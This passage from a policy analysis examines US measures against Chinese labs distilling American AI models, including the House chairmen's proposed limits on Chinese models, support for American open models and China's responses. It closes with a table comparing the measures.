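The House chairmen's report of 20 November focuses more on American buyers than on Chinese distillers. The chairmen asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Most of their recommendations would require legislation from Congress.

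In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its products because they were cheap and worked, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove them. The chairmen argue that models are harder to remove than radios because developers adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

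That is a good reason for knowing which models a supplier uses, but the comparison with telecom equipment has limits. A company that runs Kimi on its own computers sends nothing to Moonshot, whereas a carrier usually depends on its equipment maker for updates and repairs. A company can also change its model by rewriting and retesting software, which may take months but doesn't require replacing equipment on cell towers.

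Officials could enforce a limit on government purchases fairly reliably because they would need to prove only that a product was built on a Chinese model, not that copying had occurred. They could show this well by comparing weights if the supplier hands them over. If the supplier offers only an API, officials would have to rely on its word and on much weaker tests.

The limit is a poorly targeted response to distillation. It would treat a model from a Chinese lab that nobody has accused of it the same as one from Alibaba. If the limit spread to private companies, American start-ups that rely on Chinese weights would bear much of the cost. As an American purchasing rule, it would also have no effect abroad. It would not have prevented the break-ins that the chairmen describe at several South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source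 Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

One of the chairmen's findings is that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. This would leave a gap in every measure against distillation. If a lab can lawfully buy expert solutions from an American vendor, cutting off Claude's answers will raise its costs but not end its supply of training data.

### Support for American open models

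The chairmen's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. They found that the United States has no open-weight models that compete with the Chinese ones at the price and performance buyers want. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on 6 September. There is no sign that it has become law.

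This measure does not require a finding of copying. It can also work after a Chinese lab has published its weights, since users may choose an American model that performs better or has better support. Taxpayers would bear the cost if the government paid for training runs, and companies that sell closed models would face another cheap competitor.

Supporting American open models is also in tension with the effort against distillation. Under most open licences, Moonshot or Zhipu could lawfully distil a strong American open model. They would have less reason to use false accounts, but they would gain much of what the other measures are meant to keep from them. Supporting open models makes sense if the main worry is that Americans depend on Chinese software, but much less sense if it is that Chinese labs are catching up.

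### China's objections and its own controls

China's Ministry of Commerce has responded to each step. In July, after American officials spoke of investigating Chinese AI companies and possibly imposing sanctions, a spokesperson said the threats had no factual or legal basis, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson added that Washington was ignoring how close together Chinese and American models are now released. Close release dates are a fair argument against the idea that a whole model is a copy, but a weaker one against the idea that a developer used distillation late in training, which may take only weeks.

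On 9 September, the day after the joint advisory, the ministry accused Washington of politicising a normal technical practice to protect its monopoly on computing power and data. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes it as promising "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese AI firms over distillation. The ministry also alleged a double standard, saying that some American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. Thinking Machines has disclosed this, but the Chinese models' licences allowed it.

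The ministry did not name its countermeasures. China restricted exports of rare-earth metals during the 2025 tariff dispute. Many American manufacturers depend on these metals, so retaliation for sanctions could hurt industries that have nothing to do with AI.

On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne (2026) in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk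 (2026) notes in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

It is unclear whether Beijing meant the draft as an answer to Washington. If officials applied it strictly to new open-weight models, American start-ups would keep the versions they had already downloaded but lose access to later ones. The House chairmen want American companies to depend less on these models, so strict application would help achieve that, though it would harm the start-ups.

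Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met twice in the autumn, and distillation was not among the main announced results of either meeting. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that they also started an official dialogue on AI but left their competition over technology unresolved. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the computing rule took effect. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after that meeting, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

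The two leaders may have discussed distillation in private. The new dialogue would be an obvious place to discuss it, since the Chinese ministry has said it is willing to hold professional discussions. The governments could begin with the use of stolen cards and false identities, which is a crime in both countries, and leave aside whether distillation itself is wrong.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Act it targets | Proof it needs | Whom else it hits | Effect once weights are public |
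|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and existing law | Available now | Breach of terms, fraud, unauthorised access | More likely than not in a civil suit | Few besides the defendant | Money at best, no recall |
| NSTM-4 and shared intelligence | Issued 23 April | Campaigns under way | Enough for a provider to check | Customers whom a wrong tip affects | None on that model, may protect the next |
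| AI Cyber Defense Act (NIST guidance) | Bill, no known vote | Distillation by entities from four countries | None | Few, since it is voluntary | None on that model |
| Identity checks for API resellers | No federal rule apparent | False accounts and hidden resale | Customer's identity only | Students, small firms, honest resellers | None on that model |
| H.R. 8283: public list and Entity List | Committee approved 22 April, no known floor vote | Extraction by foreign entities | Reasonable cause for a listing, thin for the public list | American suppliers and cloud companies | Weights stay available, may deter the next campaign |
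| H.R. 8283: blocking sanctions | Same bill, at the president's choice | Same | A government finding, partly secret | Banks, hosts, shareholders, users of Chinese models | Could stop paid deals, doubtful for free downloads |
| Rule on overseas computing | In force since 19 November, open to comment | Access to advanced chips, not copying | Supplier's knowledge of the chips' use | Chinese firms that never distilled, data centres in third countries | Delays the next model only |
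| Limits on using Chinese models | House chairmen's recommendations | Dependence on Chinese models | That a product contains one | Start-ups and contractors | Works for the buyers it covers, not abroad |
| Support for American open models | Bill under consideration | Lack of an American alternative | None | Taxpayers, sellers of closed models | Works by offering a substitute, but also gives distillers a lawful teacher |
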